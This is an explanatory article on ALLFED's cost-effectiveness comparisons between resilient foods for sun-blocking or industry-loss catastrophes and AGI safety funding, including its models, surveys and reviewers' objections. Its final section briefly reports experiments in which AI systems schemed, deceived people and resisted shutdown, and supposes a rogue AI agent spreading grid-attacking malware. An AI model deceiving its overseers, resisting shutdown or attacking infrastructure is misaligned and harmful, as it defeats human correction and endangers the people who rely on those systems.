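# ALLFED's case for funding resilient foods compared with AGI safety

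## From the 2014 book to the first comparisons with AI safety (2014–2018)

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) is a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe that blocks the sun or stops industry. It works mainly on resilient foods, which people can produce at scale with little or no sunlight or after other shocks to farming. Earlier texts call them "alternate" or "alternative" foods. Since 2017, ALLFED's co-founder, the engineer David Denkenberger, and various colleagues have argued that the next dollar spent on preparing such foods does more for humanity's long-term future than the next dollar spent on AGI safety. AGI safety is work to prevent artificial general intelligence, AI able to do all human tasks, from causing a catastrophe. Denkenberger addresses the argument chiefly to the effective altruism movement, whose donors and researchers try to put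 money where it does the most good. Many of them rank AI as their top priority or close to it.

### The food problem

The worst case in this work is a sun-blocking catastrophe (ALLFED's term is "abrupt sunlight reduction scenario"), such as a nuclear winter or a very large volcanic eruption that cuts sunlight for years. In a full-scale nuclear war, burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and the land below would become dim, cold and dry. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations in which world production of staple crops falls by up to about 90% in the worst year. It puts the world's food stocks at around six months of supply, while Denkenberger usually assumes that sunlight would be reduced for five years or more. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods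 for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) repeats an estimate that about 90% of the people who survived the war itself would then die. That estimate assumes that trade continues and fighting stops, but that there is no aid or migration.

Denkenberger rejects storing more food for three reasons. Storing enough to feed everyone for several years would cost tens of trillions of dollars. The stocks would take years to build, so they would give little protection against a war next year. Buying grain quickly enough to matter would also raise its price and push millions of people into malnutrition now. He grants that preventing a nuclear war would be better than preparing for one, but he expects an extra dollar to achieve less there because governments and foundations already spend billions of dollars a year on prevention.

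### The book and its foods

Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce, also an engineer, set out their alternative in *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014). The publisher reissued the same text under a new ISBN as Denkenberger and Pearce (2015), so later papers cite either year. The idea came from a paper on fungi that predicted mushrooms would thrive after a global disaster and prepare the planet for a future intelligent species. Denkenberger wondered why people could not eat the mushrooms and survive. He recalled this in an interview retold in Westword's *This Organization Is Working on a Post-Apocalypse Food Plan*.

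The book makes an order-of-magnitude comparison between the calories that all humans need for five years and the energy already stored in trees, other vegetation and fossil fuels. Denkenberger and Pearce worked out how much of that energy people could convert into food, and how fast each method could grow before the stores ran out. They concluded that with planning and global cooperation most of humanity could survive even a total loss of farming. Their companion article, *Feeding Everyone* (Denkenberger and Pearce, 2015), is more explicit that this assumes no massive destruction of infrastructure and no breakdown of cooperation and trade.

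Growing crops under lamps cannot feed everyone, because each step from fuel to electricity to light to plant loses energy. In *Alternative Foods as a Solution to Global Food Supply Catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Pearce (2016) estimate that using all the world's electricity this way would feed only a small part of its population. The more promising methods don't need photosynthesis or can work with weak sunlight.

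Wood is the largest store of plant matter. Mushrooms digest it directly, in the dark, and cattle can eat some of what the mushrooms leave behind. Turning wood into sugar takes more machinery. A factory removes the lignin that stiffens the wood, then uses enzymes to split the remaining cellulose into simple sugars. Some biofuel makers already do this before fermenting the sugar into ethanol. In a famine they would skip the fermentation, and paper mills could switch to the same process.

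Certain bacteria live on methane, the main component of natural gas. A factory bubbles the gas through a steel tank of water and mineral nutrients, then harvests the bacteria and dries them into a protein-rich powder. The company Unibio has sold a version as livestock feed. Other bacteria live on carbon dioxide and hydrogen, which can be made with electricity. García Martínez and colleagues estimate that this route converts over 10% of the electrical energy into calories, compared with about 2% for microscopic algae grown under artificial light.

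Leaf protein needs the least equipment. Workers grind and press green leaves, heat or acidify the juice until the protein curdles, then separate and dry it. The product tastes bitter and grassy, the labor is heavy, and many leaves contain toxins. In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2018), an independent review of the book, Bayesian Investor gives the example of careless foragers gathering poison hemlock, and suggests that a little advance work on which leaves to use would prevent many such mistakes. García Martínez and colleagues still list a public database of safe leaves as future work.

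Seaweed and simple greenhouses need sunlight, but less warmth than open fields. Seaweed grows on ropes hung between buoys and needs no land or fresh water. García Martínez and colleagues cite a model in which seaweed production reaches the equivalent of 45% of the world's calorie needs less than a year after a severe nuclear war, if enough rope can be made in time. Untreated seaweed contains too much iodine for people to eat nearly that much. The greenhouses are wooden frames covered with plastic sheet, mostly in the tropics, where they would trap enough heat for crops that could no longer survive the cold outside. They might supply about 30% of world food needs after the first year. Nobody has tried to build them that quickly, and it is uncertain whether the plastic would hold in enough warmth without blocking too much of the remaining light.

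### How the foods have held up

The most thorough test of the factory foods is Adin Richards's *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025). Richards supposed that every crop in the United States dies at once, that none can grow again, and that the country must manage without trade. The scenario is harsher than a nuclear winter in that respect, but much milder in others, because the disaster leaves power stations, factories and people unharmed, and the United States stores far more food per head than most countries.

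Gas-fed bacteria came out best. Feeding all Americans on them would take about 16% of the country's natural gas, 6% of its electricity, and some 700 large plants costing about $530 billion, or 1.9% of GDP. Sugar from wood is a useful supplement. Converted ethanol plants, breweries and paper mills could in principle make half the country's calories, but alongside the bacteria, sugar could supply only about a third of people's diet before they ran short of fat. Mushrooms, which inspired the whole idea, did badly because they need 15 to 25 times as much wood as sugar does for the same calories. Hydrogen-fed bacteria would need three times the hydrogen America now produces. Richards also found that sealed, high-tech greenhouses would use more electricity than the country makes, but this is weak evidence about ALLFED's plastic-sheet greenhouses. Richards excluded leaves by assumption and did not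 test seaweed farming, so the case for those two still rests largely on work by ALLFED's own researchers and their collaborators.

Time is the main difficulty. If the disaster struck in September, just before the corn and soy harvest, rationed stocks would last about 22 months. A first gas-fermentation plant takes almost 50 months to build at a normal pace. Under aggressive assumptions about waived permits and hurried suppliers, Richards cut this to 28.8 months, or 22.4 if engineers had built such a plant before, so even in the best case the plant would be ready only just in time. If the disaster struck in December, after the harvest, stocks would last nearly 70 months and the problem would mostly go away. The six months saved by experience are a good argument for ALLFED's proposal to draw up plans and build pilot plants in advance, and they make it hard to believe that the book's foods could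 simply be improvised.

Some farming would continue in a severe nuclear winter. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that rationing, cutting waste, and giving people the grain that now goes to animals and biofuels would raise the available food from 15% to 51% of what the world needs. Resilient foods would have to supply the rest. If international trade in food stopped completely, famine would reach between 32% and 85% of the population even with several resilient foods in production. The book left politics to others. Bayesian Investor finds this defensible, since the politics of a plan that can save 95% of people differ from those of a plan that can save 30%. But the largest uncertainty therefore lies outside the engineering. The assumption that industry still works also lies outside it, and without industry people would need a different set of foods.

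### ALLFED and the 2016 estimate

According to Westword, Denkenberger founded ALLFED with Ray Taylor in 2017 because he had decided that publishing research was not enough and that governments and companies needed response plans. Most of its money has come from individual donors and philanthropists, including Denkenberger.

By then Denkenberger and Pearce had already estimated the cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for a milder and more likely disaster, a sudden loss of about 10% of world food production. A regional nuclear war, a large eruption, or extreme weather in several farming regions at once could cause such a shortfall. The world could easily consume a tenth less by wasting less food and feeding fewer animals, but grain prices would roughly triple first, and the poorest people could not afford grain. *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural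 Catastrophes Globally* (Denkenberger and Pearce, 2016) put the yearly chance of such a shortfall at about 1% and the expected deaths at 500 million. In this scenario, resilient foods would serve mainly as animal feed. Livestock eat 35% of the world's grain, and replacing that grain would cover an 18% shortfall.

They used a Monte Carlo model, which repeats a calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges and so produces a range of results. The key input was the chance that the foods would work as planned, which they set at 0.1% to 1% with the level of preparation in 2016, and at 7% to 70% after planning, research and development costing a total of several tens of millions of dollars or more. They estimated a cost of $0.20 to $400 per expected life saved, which counts the lives the foods would save multiplied by the probability that anyone will need them. For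 comparison, they cited about $3,000 per life saved for the best charities working on global poverty.

A rough calculation with middling values shows where the low cost per life comes from. A 1% yearly chance of 500 million deaths is 5 million expected deaths a year. If the foods have a 22% chance of preventing them and the preparation stays useful for 19 years, spending about $70 million saves about 20 million expected lives, at $3 to $4 each. The cost stays low even under quite pessimistic inputs because the number of deaths is so large. But the 22% is a judgement, since the literature offered no values for it, and the expected number of lives saved is proportional to it.

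### The first comparison with AI safety

In 2017 Denkenberger applied the method to the long-term future. He now measured outcomes by the chance of an existential catastrophe (an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential) instead of by lives. He counted only catastrophes in which civilization collapses and never recovers.

For a full-scale nuclear war, the model multiplies four probabilities: the yearly chance of the war (0.02% to 7%), the chance that farming then collapses (6% to 40%), the chance that civilization falls as well (45% to 85%), and the chance that it never recovers (0.3% to 30%). *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food in the United States* (Denkenberger and Pearce, 2017) informed the second figure. It estimated a chance of about 20% that such a war would cause mass starvation in America. The last two figures came from informal conference polls of ten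 or twenty people each. The product is a mean risk of about 2 in 10,000 a year, to which 10% shortfalls add about 1 in 100,000. Denkenberger then assumed that $100 million of planning and research would raise the chance of preventing the collapse from a few percent to somewhere between 35% and 75%.

Averaged over the $100 million, each dollar reduced existential risk by about 3 parts in 100 billion. For AI he adapted a model from the Oxford Prioritisation Project, which gave a reduction of 8 parts in a trillion for a dollar added to an assumed $3 billion. At these rates, averting a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe (a microprobability) cost about $33,000 through food and $125,000 through AI safety.

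This compares an average cost-effectiveness with a marginal one. Average cost-effectiveness is what a whole budget achieves per dollar, while marginal cost-effectiveness is what the next dollar achieves, which is the figure a donor needs. To convert between them, Denkenberger assumed logarithmic returns, meaning that the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the money already spent. After *x* dollars, the next one is worth *k/x* for some constant *k*, and raising the total from *a* to *b* is worth *k* ln(*b/a*). He put past spending on resilient foods at just under $1 million, mostly volunteers' time. If spending rises from $1 million to $100 million, the first added dollar is therefore worth about 20 times the average added dollar and 100 times the last. He thus found resilient foods to be 60 times as cost-effective as AI safety for the next dollar, 3 times as cost-effective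 on average, and half as cost-effective for the 100 millionth dollar.

The hundredfold difference in value between the first dollar and the last is therefore an assumption of the model, and it depends on what counts as past spending. Denkenberger acknowledged that companies may well have spent tens of millions of dollars on mushrooms and gas-fed bacteria for their own reasons. If $10 million of that counts, the next dollar is worth only 10 times as much as the last. He replied that the first things to fund were cheap ones that no company had touched, such as working out how to get the information to national leaders during a crisis. Bayesian Investor, who gave ALLFED a small donation, guessed that returns fall much faster, with high value for a few hundred thousand dollars and "strongly diminishing returns after that", which would support funding the next dollar but not spending $100 million.

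### The 2018 revision

Denkenberger's update of 2018, *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, raised all three ratios at least fivefold.

| Money spent on resilient foods | Ratio to AI safety, 2017 | Ratio to AI safety, 2018 | Confidence that foods are better, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 millionth dollar | 0.5 | 3 | about 60% |
| Average over $100 million | 3 | 15 | about 80% |
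| The next dollar | 60 | 300 | about 90–95% |

Most of the rise came from counting more kinds of long-term harm; the foods themselves had not improved. A civilization that survived a famine might be so damaged that later catastrophes, such as global totalitarianism, became more likely. The famine might also leave people with worse values, which they would then build into AGI, and a sufficiently powerful AGI could make those values permanent. Denkenberger asked 31 researchers on global catastrophic risk to estimate the total damage, and seven answered, including himself. On average, they estimated that a full-scale nuclear war would cost humanity 17% of its long-term potential and that a 10% food shortfall would cost 5%. The 2017 model had implied only about 0.13% for the shortfall, so the survey raised this estimate nearly fortyfold.

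Two other changes weakened the case for the foods. Denkenberger repaired some badly behaved distributions in the AI model, which doubled the cost-effectiveness of AI safety. The researchers were also less hopeful about preparation than he had been. They expected $100 million to remove 17% of the long-term loss from nuclear war and 25% of the loss from a 10% shortfall. The ratios rose anyway, which shows how strongly the new harms affect the results. The evidence for those harms is the judgement of seven people, at least one of whom had a stake in the answer.

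The last column of the table needs careful reading because a ratio of means and a confidence measure different things. Suppose one option achieves 1 unit of good in nine draws out of ten and 1,000 units in the tenth, while another always achieves 10. The first has a mean about ten times as high, but it is the better choice in only one draw out of ten. The 100 millionth dollar is a less extreme case, with a threefold advantage in the means but only 60% confidence, because the highest draws pull up the mean. Denkenberger considered the confidences more robust than the ratios, given uncertainties that span orders of magnitude. Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute put his own inputs into the same model and got a similar mean with narrower ranges, so his confidence was higher, at nearly 100% for the next dollar and about 80% for the 100 millionth. The 2022 paper raised Denkenberger's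 60% to 86%. None of these confidences accounts for the possibility that the model's structure is wrong.

Sandberg disagreed sharply on one point, the value of preparing for 10% shortfalls. Denkenberger and the survey respondents rated it about as valuable for the far future as preparing for full-scale nuclear war, because the smaller disasters are more frequent. Sandberg rated it a hundred times lower. Denkenberger's own intuition was somewhere in between, because he suspected that long-term damage grows faster than the immediate death toll.

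A commenter objected to the assumed probability of nuclear war. The upper bound of 7% a year implies a war about every 14 years, but there had been none for more than seventy years, which would have less than a 1% chance of happening at that rate. Denkenberger had argued in the post that the range covered only wars started by mistake, not deliberate attacks. He also noted that the world had seen one nuclear war in 73 years, or 1.4% a year, though he granted that this figure is not directly comparable with the range. The objection has some force, because the top of a skewed range like this contributes much of the mean. Readers can adjust for it, since the nuclear part of the result is proportional to the probability of war, and someone who thinks war is half as likely can halve that part. With no nuclear winter, the 2017 model put the foods at slightly under half the cost-effectiveness of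 AI safety, averaged over the $100 million.

Denkenberger also allowed for moral hazard, the danger that a food backup would make leaders more willing to consider nuclear war. Fear of nuclear winter had probably helped to shrink nuclear arsenals, and a known remedy might weaken that fear. He reduced the estimated benefit by only 4% for nuclear war and 2% for the smaller shortfalls, because he thought leaders deciding whether to launch give little thought to famine in other countries.

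In both years he wrote that he did "not advocate a reduction in AI funding", and he continued to call AI extremely important. He hoped for new money, including from donors who find the claims about AI implausible or who care mostly about people alive today. He proposed spending most of the $100 million within a few years, because a war could come at any time and specialists in fields such as biofuels could start work as soon as they had funding. In 2017 he put AI safety funding at about $10 million a year, so under his proposal resilient foods would have received more money than AI safety for a while.

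## The 2022 paper's model, its results and the reviewers' objections

A peer-reviewed journal published the comparison in February 2022, with Sandberg and Pearce among the co-authors. Denkenberger and colleagues built one model and ran it with two sets of inputs. The S (survey) model combines a survey of researchers on global catastrophic risk with Denkenberger's own judgement, and the E (expert) model uses Sandberg's judgement. Each has one half for resilient foods and one for AGI safety, and both halves measure the share of humanity's long-term potential that a dollar saves. The AGI safety half is the same in both models.

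### A worked example

The paper uses a Monte Carlo model with up to 32,000 draws. To make the logic easier to follow, the sums here use one mid-range value for each input, so they only illustrate the paper's calculation.

For food, take the S model and count only full-scale nuclear war. The chance of war is 0.6% a year, the war would cost humanity 42% of its long-term potential, and preparation would avert 30% of that loss. Preparation stays useful for 20 years and costs $80 million:

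0.006 × 0.42 × 0.30 × 20 ÷ $80,000,000 ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar

For AGI safety, the model's first input is the share of humanity's potential at risk, which is a weighted average of two estimates. One, about 4%, is the total existential risk over the next 100 years (16%) multiplied by the share of that risk that comes from AGI (26%). The other is a direct guess of 8%. The first estimate gets two-thirds of the weight, so the average is about 5.5%.

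The model then supposes that about 500 people will be working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. On average, each of the 500 extra researchers would avert 3% ÷ 500. Under logarithmic returns the first of them is worth more than the average, by a factor of 1/ln 2, or about 1.4. A researcher who joins now also attracts others and so counts as 2.3 people. A career costs $6 million:

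0.055 × (0.03 ÷ 500) × 1.4 × 2.3 ÷ $6,000,000 ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹² per dollar

In the model, resilient foods are about 100 times as cost-effective as AGI safety, and more than 200 times once 10% food shortfalls are included. Some of the assumptions favor AGI safety. The model assigns no cost to the extra 1.3 recruits, and it counts AGI risk over a century but food preparedness over only 20 years.

The 500 researchers at $6 million each come to $3 billion, the amount of other AGI safety spending that both the paper and the 2017 model assume. Denkenberger and colleagues call this conservative because donors had already pledged over $1 billion, but one of their three sources for the pledges is a news report of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, which is not a pledge to safety research. The assumption matters because if there were only 100 researchers, one more would be worth five times as much.

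### The published results

| Money spent on resilient foods | Ratio to AGI safety, S model | Confidence that foods are better, S model | Ratio to AGI safety, E model | Confidence that foods are better, E model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | about 4 | 93% |
| Average over the budget | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| The next dollar | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |

The paper's text gives 3, but its table gives 4. The text also puts the next dollar at 5 times the average in the S model, while the table implies 20 times, about what logarithmic returns give. The 86% figure for the 100 millionth dollar comes from the preprint's abstract, which still has older results. The abstract of the accepted version that Denkenberger and colleagues deposited at Oxford gives 84%.

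The average ratio of 20 is far below the roughly 200 that mid-range inputs give. The published ratios, like those of 2018, compare means, so extreme draws affect them strongly. In the AGI half, the model divides by the number of researchers, which follows a normal distribution with a 5th percentile of only 90, so a draw occasionally lands near zero. With 5 researchers instead of 500, one more is worth a hundred times as much. A few such draws can raise the mean for AGI safety and so lower the ratio.

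The published ranges suggest that this happened. The E model's inputs imply a mean of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the average food dollar. With a ratio of 10, the mean for AGI safety is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, twice its 95th percentile. So the ratios probably understate food's lead in a typical draw.

The two models' totals are much closer than their component estimates. Each year that preparation is brought forward is worth 0.2% of humanity's long-term potential in the S model, but only 0.008% in the E model. Sandberg's inputs to the E model offset most of this difference, because he assumes that preparation costs half as much and stays useful for about 75 years, roughly the time industry takes to replace its infrastructure. That is a long time for a food plan to stay useful if AGI arrives within that period, since the paper accepts that AGI would either destroy humanity or make such famines much easier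 to survive.

### The survey

ALLFED sent its questions to 32 researchers, and eight replied. Four of the eight were ALLFED affiliates, and two had co-written the paper. The model uses their answers to estimate how much each catastrophe would damage humanity's long-term potential and how much of that damage preparation would avert. Denkenberger and colleagues later explained that each run of the model picks one of the eight answers at random.

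The answers differ strangely from those of 2018, when seven people had replied.

| Mean answer | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Potential lost in a full-scale nuclear war | 17% | 42% |
| Share of that loss averted by about $100 million | 17% | 30% |
| Potential lost in a 10% shortfall | 5% | 13% |
| Share of that loss averted by about $100 million | 25% | 30% |

One more reply cannot explain the rise from 17% to 42%, or the rise from 17% to 30% in the second row. If seven answers had a mean of 17%, an eighth answer of 100% would raise it only to about 27%. The respondents may have revised their answers, or the earlier figures may have come from curves fitted to the data, since the 2022 paper used the data "directly instead of constructing continuous distributions". The paper does not explain the change or mention the earlier means.

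The food half of the model is proportional to these numbers, so with the 2018 means the S model's ratios would fall to between a quarter and a third of the published ones. The 100 millionth dollar would then be only about 1.5 to 2 times as good as AGI safety, though the next dollar would still be around 100 times as good.

For comparison, the paper cites an estimate by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that ranks global problems, that nuclear war would reduce humanity's potential by 30%. Sandberg's figure is 7%. The estimates for 10% shortfalls differ by a much larger factor, with a mean of 13% in the survey and 0.03% from Sandberg. This is the input on which the paper's authors disagree most, and the paper's sensitivity analysis found that it has the most influence on the S model's result.

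Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge the survey's weaknesses. Respondents could guess what ALLFED hoped to hear, and the ALLFED affiliates among them probably overestimated both the harm from a nuclear war and how much funding would reduce it. The wording also encouraged high estimates. One question asked for the "reduction in the potential of humanity" from a nuclear war, which presumes that there would be a reduction, and another asked what percentage of the impact $100 million would mitigate. They kept the survey because they thought eight people's opinions were better than their own.

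### The chance of war, and moral hazard

The 2022 paper largely accepts the 2018 objection that a 7% yearly chance of nuclear war is hard to reconcile with decades without one. The old range came from Barrett and colleagues' 2013 analysis of how a false alarm could start a war between Russia and the United States. Denkenberger and colleagues turned it into a beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown probability, with parameters 0.61 and 30.19. Its mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of both, or about 2%. Each year without a war adds one to the second parameter. The warning systems in the analysis date from about 1975, so 47 years without a war raise the second parameter to 77.19 and lower the mean to about 0.8%.

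The model then assumes that peace continues and keeps lowering the probability, which gives an average of about 0.6% a year over the period when preparation is useful. The top of the range is now 2%. Sandberg estimated a similar 0.5% from 77 years without nuclear war. The S model still leaves out deliberate attacks and any war with China, so the new figure may well be too low.

This correction cut the mean chance of war to about a third of its 2018 value. On its own, it would have considerably weakened the case for resilient foods, but the higher survey answers more than quadrupled the nuclear part of the estimate, which outweighed the correction.

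The paper supports its estimate of moral hazard, previously a guess, with a calculation. Research on nuclear winter raised the expected death toll of a war from hundreds of millions to billions, an increase of roughly 1,000%. Arsenals shrank by about 20% before the Cold War ended, and Mikhail Gorbachev named the research as one reason. The weapons given up were probably aimed at less populated places, so the potential damage fell by perhaps 10%. Dividing 10% by 1,000% gives an elasticity of 0.01, so the paper concludes that a food backup would lose about 1% of its benefit through moral hazard. The S model uses 4% to be cautious. The E model uses 0.4% because the Soviet Union was also running out of money.

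The same history allows a more pessimistic estimate. If a food backup removed the fear of nuclear winter, governments might undo the whole 10% reduction. A war would then do about 11% more damage, cancelling roughly a quarter of a 30% benefit. That is much more than 4%, but still far too little to reverse the comparison.

### How many inputs must be wrong

Denkenberger and colleagues tested the result by moving inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges until funding AGI safety was more cost-effective than spending the next dollar on resilient foods. In the S model, this took three changes: a tiny chance of war, little long-term harm from 10% shortfalls, and preparation that averts only 3% of the loss from nuclear war. The E model required two more, a cost of $100 million and a useful life of only 30 years. They conclude that the case for funding resilient foods now is robust within the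 model's assumptions.

The test covers only the next dollar, where food has its largest lead. For the 100 millionth dollar in the S model, two changes would probably be enough to put AGI safety ahead. Shortening the useful life from 20 years to 5 cuts the ratio of food's cost-effectiveness to AGI safety's from 6 to 1.5, and raising the cost to $190 million as well brings it below 1.

The test also left every AGI safety input unchanged. The worked example's five inputs have optimistic ends of 20% of potential at risk, 90 researchers, 10% of bad outcomes averted by doubling their work, 5 recruits for each new researcher, and $3 million a career. Using all five raises the cost-effectiveness of AGI safety to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar. That matches the average dollar spent on resilient foods once shortfalls are included, but it is only about a twentieth of the figure for the next dollar spent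 on them. So the claim that the next dollar does more good if spent on resilient foods holds even with the inputs most favourable to AGI safety within the paper's ranges, provided that returns to food spending are logarithmic.

### The Unjournal evaluations

That proviso was among the points criticised in three public reviews in 2023. The Unjournal, which commissions open evaluations of research, chose the paper as the first it would evaluate. In *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*, David Reinstein (2023) introduced the evaluators as Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst; Anca Hanea, a probabilist who studies expert judgement; and Scott Janzwood, a political scientist. Bates gave the paper an overall rating of 40 out of 100, Hanea 80 and Janzwood 65. Janzwood, who disclosed a friendship with Sandberg, did not feel qualified to rate the methods. Bates's criticism was by far the most detailed,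 but Bates also doubted that any other paper would be as relevant to global priorities.

Bates's main complaint was that the paper compares food with AGI safety and never with doing nothing. A mediocre case for food could then look excellent beside a poor case for AGI safety, and if both did harm, the ratio would not reveal it. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that the paper does chart absolute values. They added that they could have used a benchmark from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which had estimated that its last dollar would reduce existential risk at a rate of 0.05 basis points per billion dollars (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). They put their own median at 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar, "or 500 basis points per $billion", about 10,000 times the benchmark.

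The conversion is wrong. Multiplying 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ by a billion gives 0.2, which is 20%, or 2,000 basis points, so the reply understates its own case by a factor of four. *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge’s Climate Change Fund*, the source of the reply's benchmark, correctly converts the S model's range to between 20 and 20,000 basis points. It also cautions that such figures don't really apply to a full billion dollars, because the model covers a budget of about $100 million. The same page puts the paper's range for AGI safety at 0.2 to 100 basis points, all of it above Open Philanthropy's benchmark. This partly answers the worry that resilient foods were compared with an unusually weak alternative. But it doesn't show that the estimate for foods is right, since the absolute value rests on the same survey as the ratio.

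Doing nothing might also turn out better than the paper assumes. Bates argued that if resilient foods could be sold cheaply enough to save poor people in a 10% shortfall, their producers would make large profits, so companies should develop them without charitable funding. The paper's answer is that companies making bacterial protein or sugar from wood don't plan for global catastrophes, so they would not prepare to convert factories quickly. This seems right about emergency planning but less convincing about developing the foods, because several companies already sell or are developing them.

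Bates questioned the assumption of logarithmic returns because the paper seemed to describe something more like an invention. Survey respondents estimated the effect of spending about $100 million, and if Bates is right, that money achieves nothing until the last of it arrives and the food exists. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that the budget covers separate pieces of research, planning and piloting, and that early research is cheap and raises the chance of success even without the rest. They are surely right that some steps are useful alone, such as working out which foods to prioritise. But nobody has measured how quickly the returns fall, and the paper used only a logarithmic curve. A reader who sides with Bates would use the averages of 20 and 10 instead of the ratios of 400 and 100.

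Bates was harsher about the cost, saying it seemed "prima facie absurd" that $86 million (the paper rounds its mean to $80 million) could remove some 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war, particularly because the sum appeared to include nothing for spreading the knowledge or for raw materials, and the model assumes that distribution chains survive. The paper had defended its figure by pointing to pilot plants, which cost about $10 million each, and to international crop research centres, which spend $20 million to $50 million a year. The authors replied that they count only spending before a disaster. They also conceded that the estimate "is likely low" and said they had since raised it, but gave no new number. If the benefits stay the same, the budget would have to be about 20 times as large in the S model, or 10 times as large in the E model, to eliminate the average advantage.

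The paper also applies no discount rate to costs or benefits, which Bates thought most economics editors would reject outright. The authors called this an important matter for future work. It probably affects the comparison less than Bates feared, because the paper measures the benefits of both resilient foods and AGI safety as shares of the same future's value, so discounting that future would reduce both. The omission matters more to anyone deciding whether to fund either one instead of something that helps people today.

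Bates criticised the E model as a survey with one respondent, Sandberg, who was also an author. Agreement between the two models would then be weak evidence, especially if Sandberg had already seen the other results. According to the reply, Sandberg was not shown the S model's inputs, though people in so small a field may all have anchored on the same early estimates. Sandberg's numbers for 10% shortfalls differ so much from the S model's that copying seems unlikely. Bates also argued that an agricultural economist might have been a better judge of some of the inputs, and that objection still stands.

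Hanea asked how the food and AGI halves could be independent. The authors agreed that they are not. AI might come to control nuclear weapons, a war might destroy the factories that make AI chips, and the survivors might rely more on autonomous systems. The authors left these links out because modelling them properly would have taken too much space. The simplest link has a small effect, since a 5.5% chance that AGI ruins the future anyway would reduce the value of food preparation by at most about 5.5%. The other links could favour either resilient foods or AGI safety. Hanea also noted that nobody had tested the model's structure, and the authors answered only that an earlier version had counted fewer kinds of harm. The lack of testing is a serious gap, because the 2018 change of structure had raised the ratios so much.

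Janzwood worried that readers outside the field might take "84% confidence" for a frequency observed in some kind of trial, when it comes from layers of expert opinion. Janzwood suggested giving policymakers a phrase such as "high confidence" instead. In ALLFED's own web summary, by contrast, Denkenberger and colleagues report a confidence of "at least 84%" and suggest that resilient foods should be a top priority. They leave out the paper's warning that uncertainty about the model and the theory greatly reduces its authors' overall confidence.

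Bates concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI risk to resilient foods "on the basis of this paper alone". The authors replied that they wanted new money for resilient foods rather than a transfer from AGI safety, as in the earlier versions.

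## Loss of electricity and industry, including by AI (2016–2026)

Gas-fed bacteria and sugar from wood did best in Richards's test, but both are made in factories that need electricity. ALLFED therefore has a separate plan for a regional or global electricity failure that stops the industry depending on it while the sun still shines. Denkenberger and several co-authors published the plan's main elements in 2016. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compared the plan with AGI safety. The AGI half of the comparison is the same as in the 2022 food paper.

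### From a blackout to a famine

Without electricity, oil wells, refineries and pipelines stop, and so do the factories that make fertilizer and pesticides. Farmers can continue for a while on stored supplies. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2023) estimates how long those supplies would last. Diesel stocks would run the world's farm machinery for about a year, leaving the gasoline for essential transport. Leftover nitrogen fertilizer would cover only about 12% of a normal year's use. Powered irrigation would stop at once, and irrigated land is about a fifth of farmland but grows 40% of the world's food.

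To estimate how these shortages would affect harvests, they fitted a statistical model of how crop yields now vary around the world with fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation, machinery and climate. They then reduced the inputs in the model to the amounts that would be left.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, after stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
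| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybean | 15% | 42% |

Parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75%, while Africa, where farmers use fewer industrial inputs, would lose about 26% on average. These figures come from comparing places, which can mislead. In the model, for instance, rice yields rise by over 10% without pesticides. The model also leaves out improved seed varieties for lack of data, so Moersdorf and colleagues think it probably understates the losses. Denkenberger was more pessimistic at a 2018 workshop in London, where he said Americans farming by hand might get only a third as much food from the same land.

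In theory, the world could offset much of a 35% to 48% loss in crop yields by no longer feeding grain to animals. Transport is probably the harder problem, because most of the food would be far from the cities. The yield study assumes that some transport survives. Repairs would also be slow, since large transformers take 12 to 24 months to make even when factories are working.

### Causes, and the links to AI

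ALLFED considers four main causes of such a loss. A solar storm can burn out transformers connected to long power lines. The Carrington event of 1859 damaged telegraph lines, the only electrical network of its day, and a similar storm now might disable about a tenth of world industry, mostly at high latitudes. Two much stronger storms seem to have struck in the last 2,000 years. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that wrecks transformers and electronics. A single explosion could affect the whole contiguous United States, and several could black out much of the world.

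An extreme pandemic would cut power more slowly. Sick or frightened workers would stay at home, so nobody would repair the grid after ordinary storms. Small blackouts would then unbalance supply and demand until power stations shut down automatically, with too few staff to restart them. Phones, water and fuel production would fail next, making it hard to deliver spare parts. The remaining cause is a cyberattack. Malware has already cut power in part of Ukraine, but a global blackout would need coordinated attacks on many grids.

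AI could contribute in three ways. The most direct is a computer virus that uses narrow AI (AI built for a particular kind of task) to attack the grids. Denkenberger named this cause at the London workshop, and it appears again in the draft of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* that he, Sandberg and colleagues posted online in 2019. The published paper mentions only coordinated cyberattacks and reports no known estimate of how likely a global one is. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, cites experiments in which AI systems schemed, deceived people and resisted shutdown, and gives the hypothetical example of a rogue agent spreading malware that exploits many unknown software flaws. This makes an AI-run attack easier to take seriously, but it doesn't provide the probability of blackouts on several continents at once,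 which the cost-effectiveness model needs.

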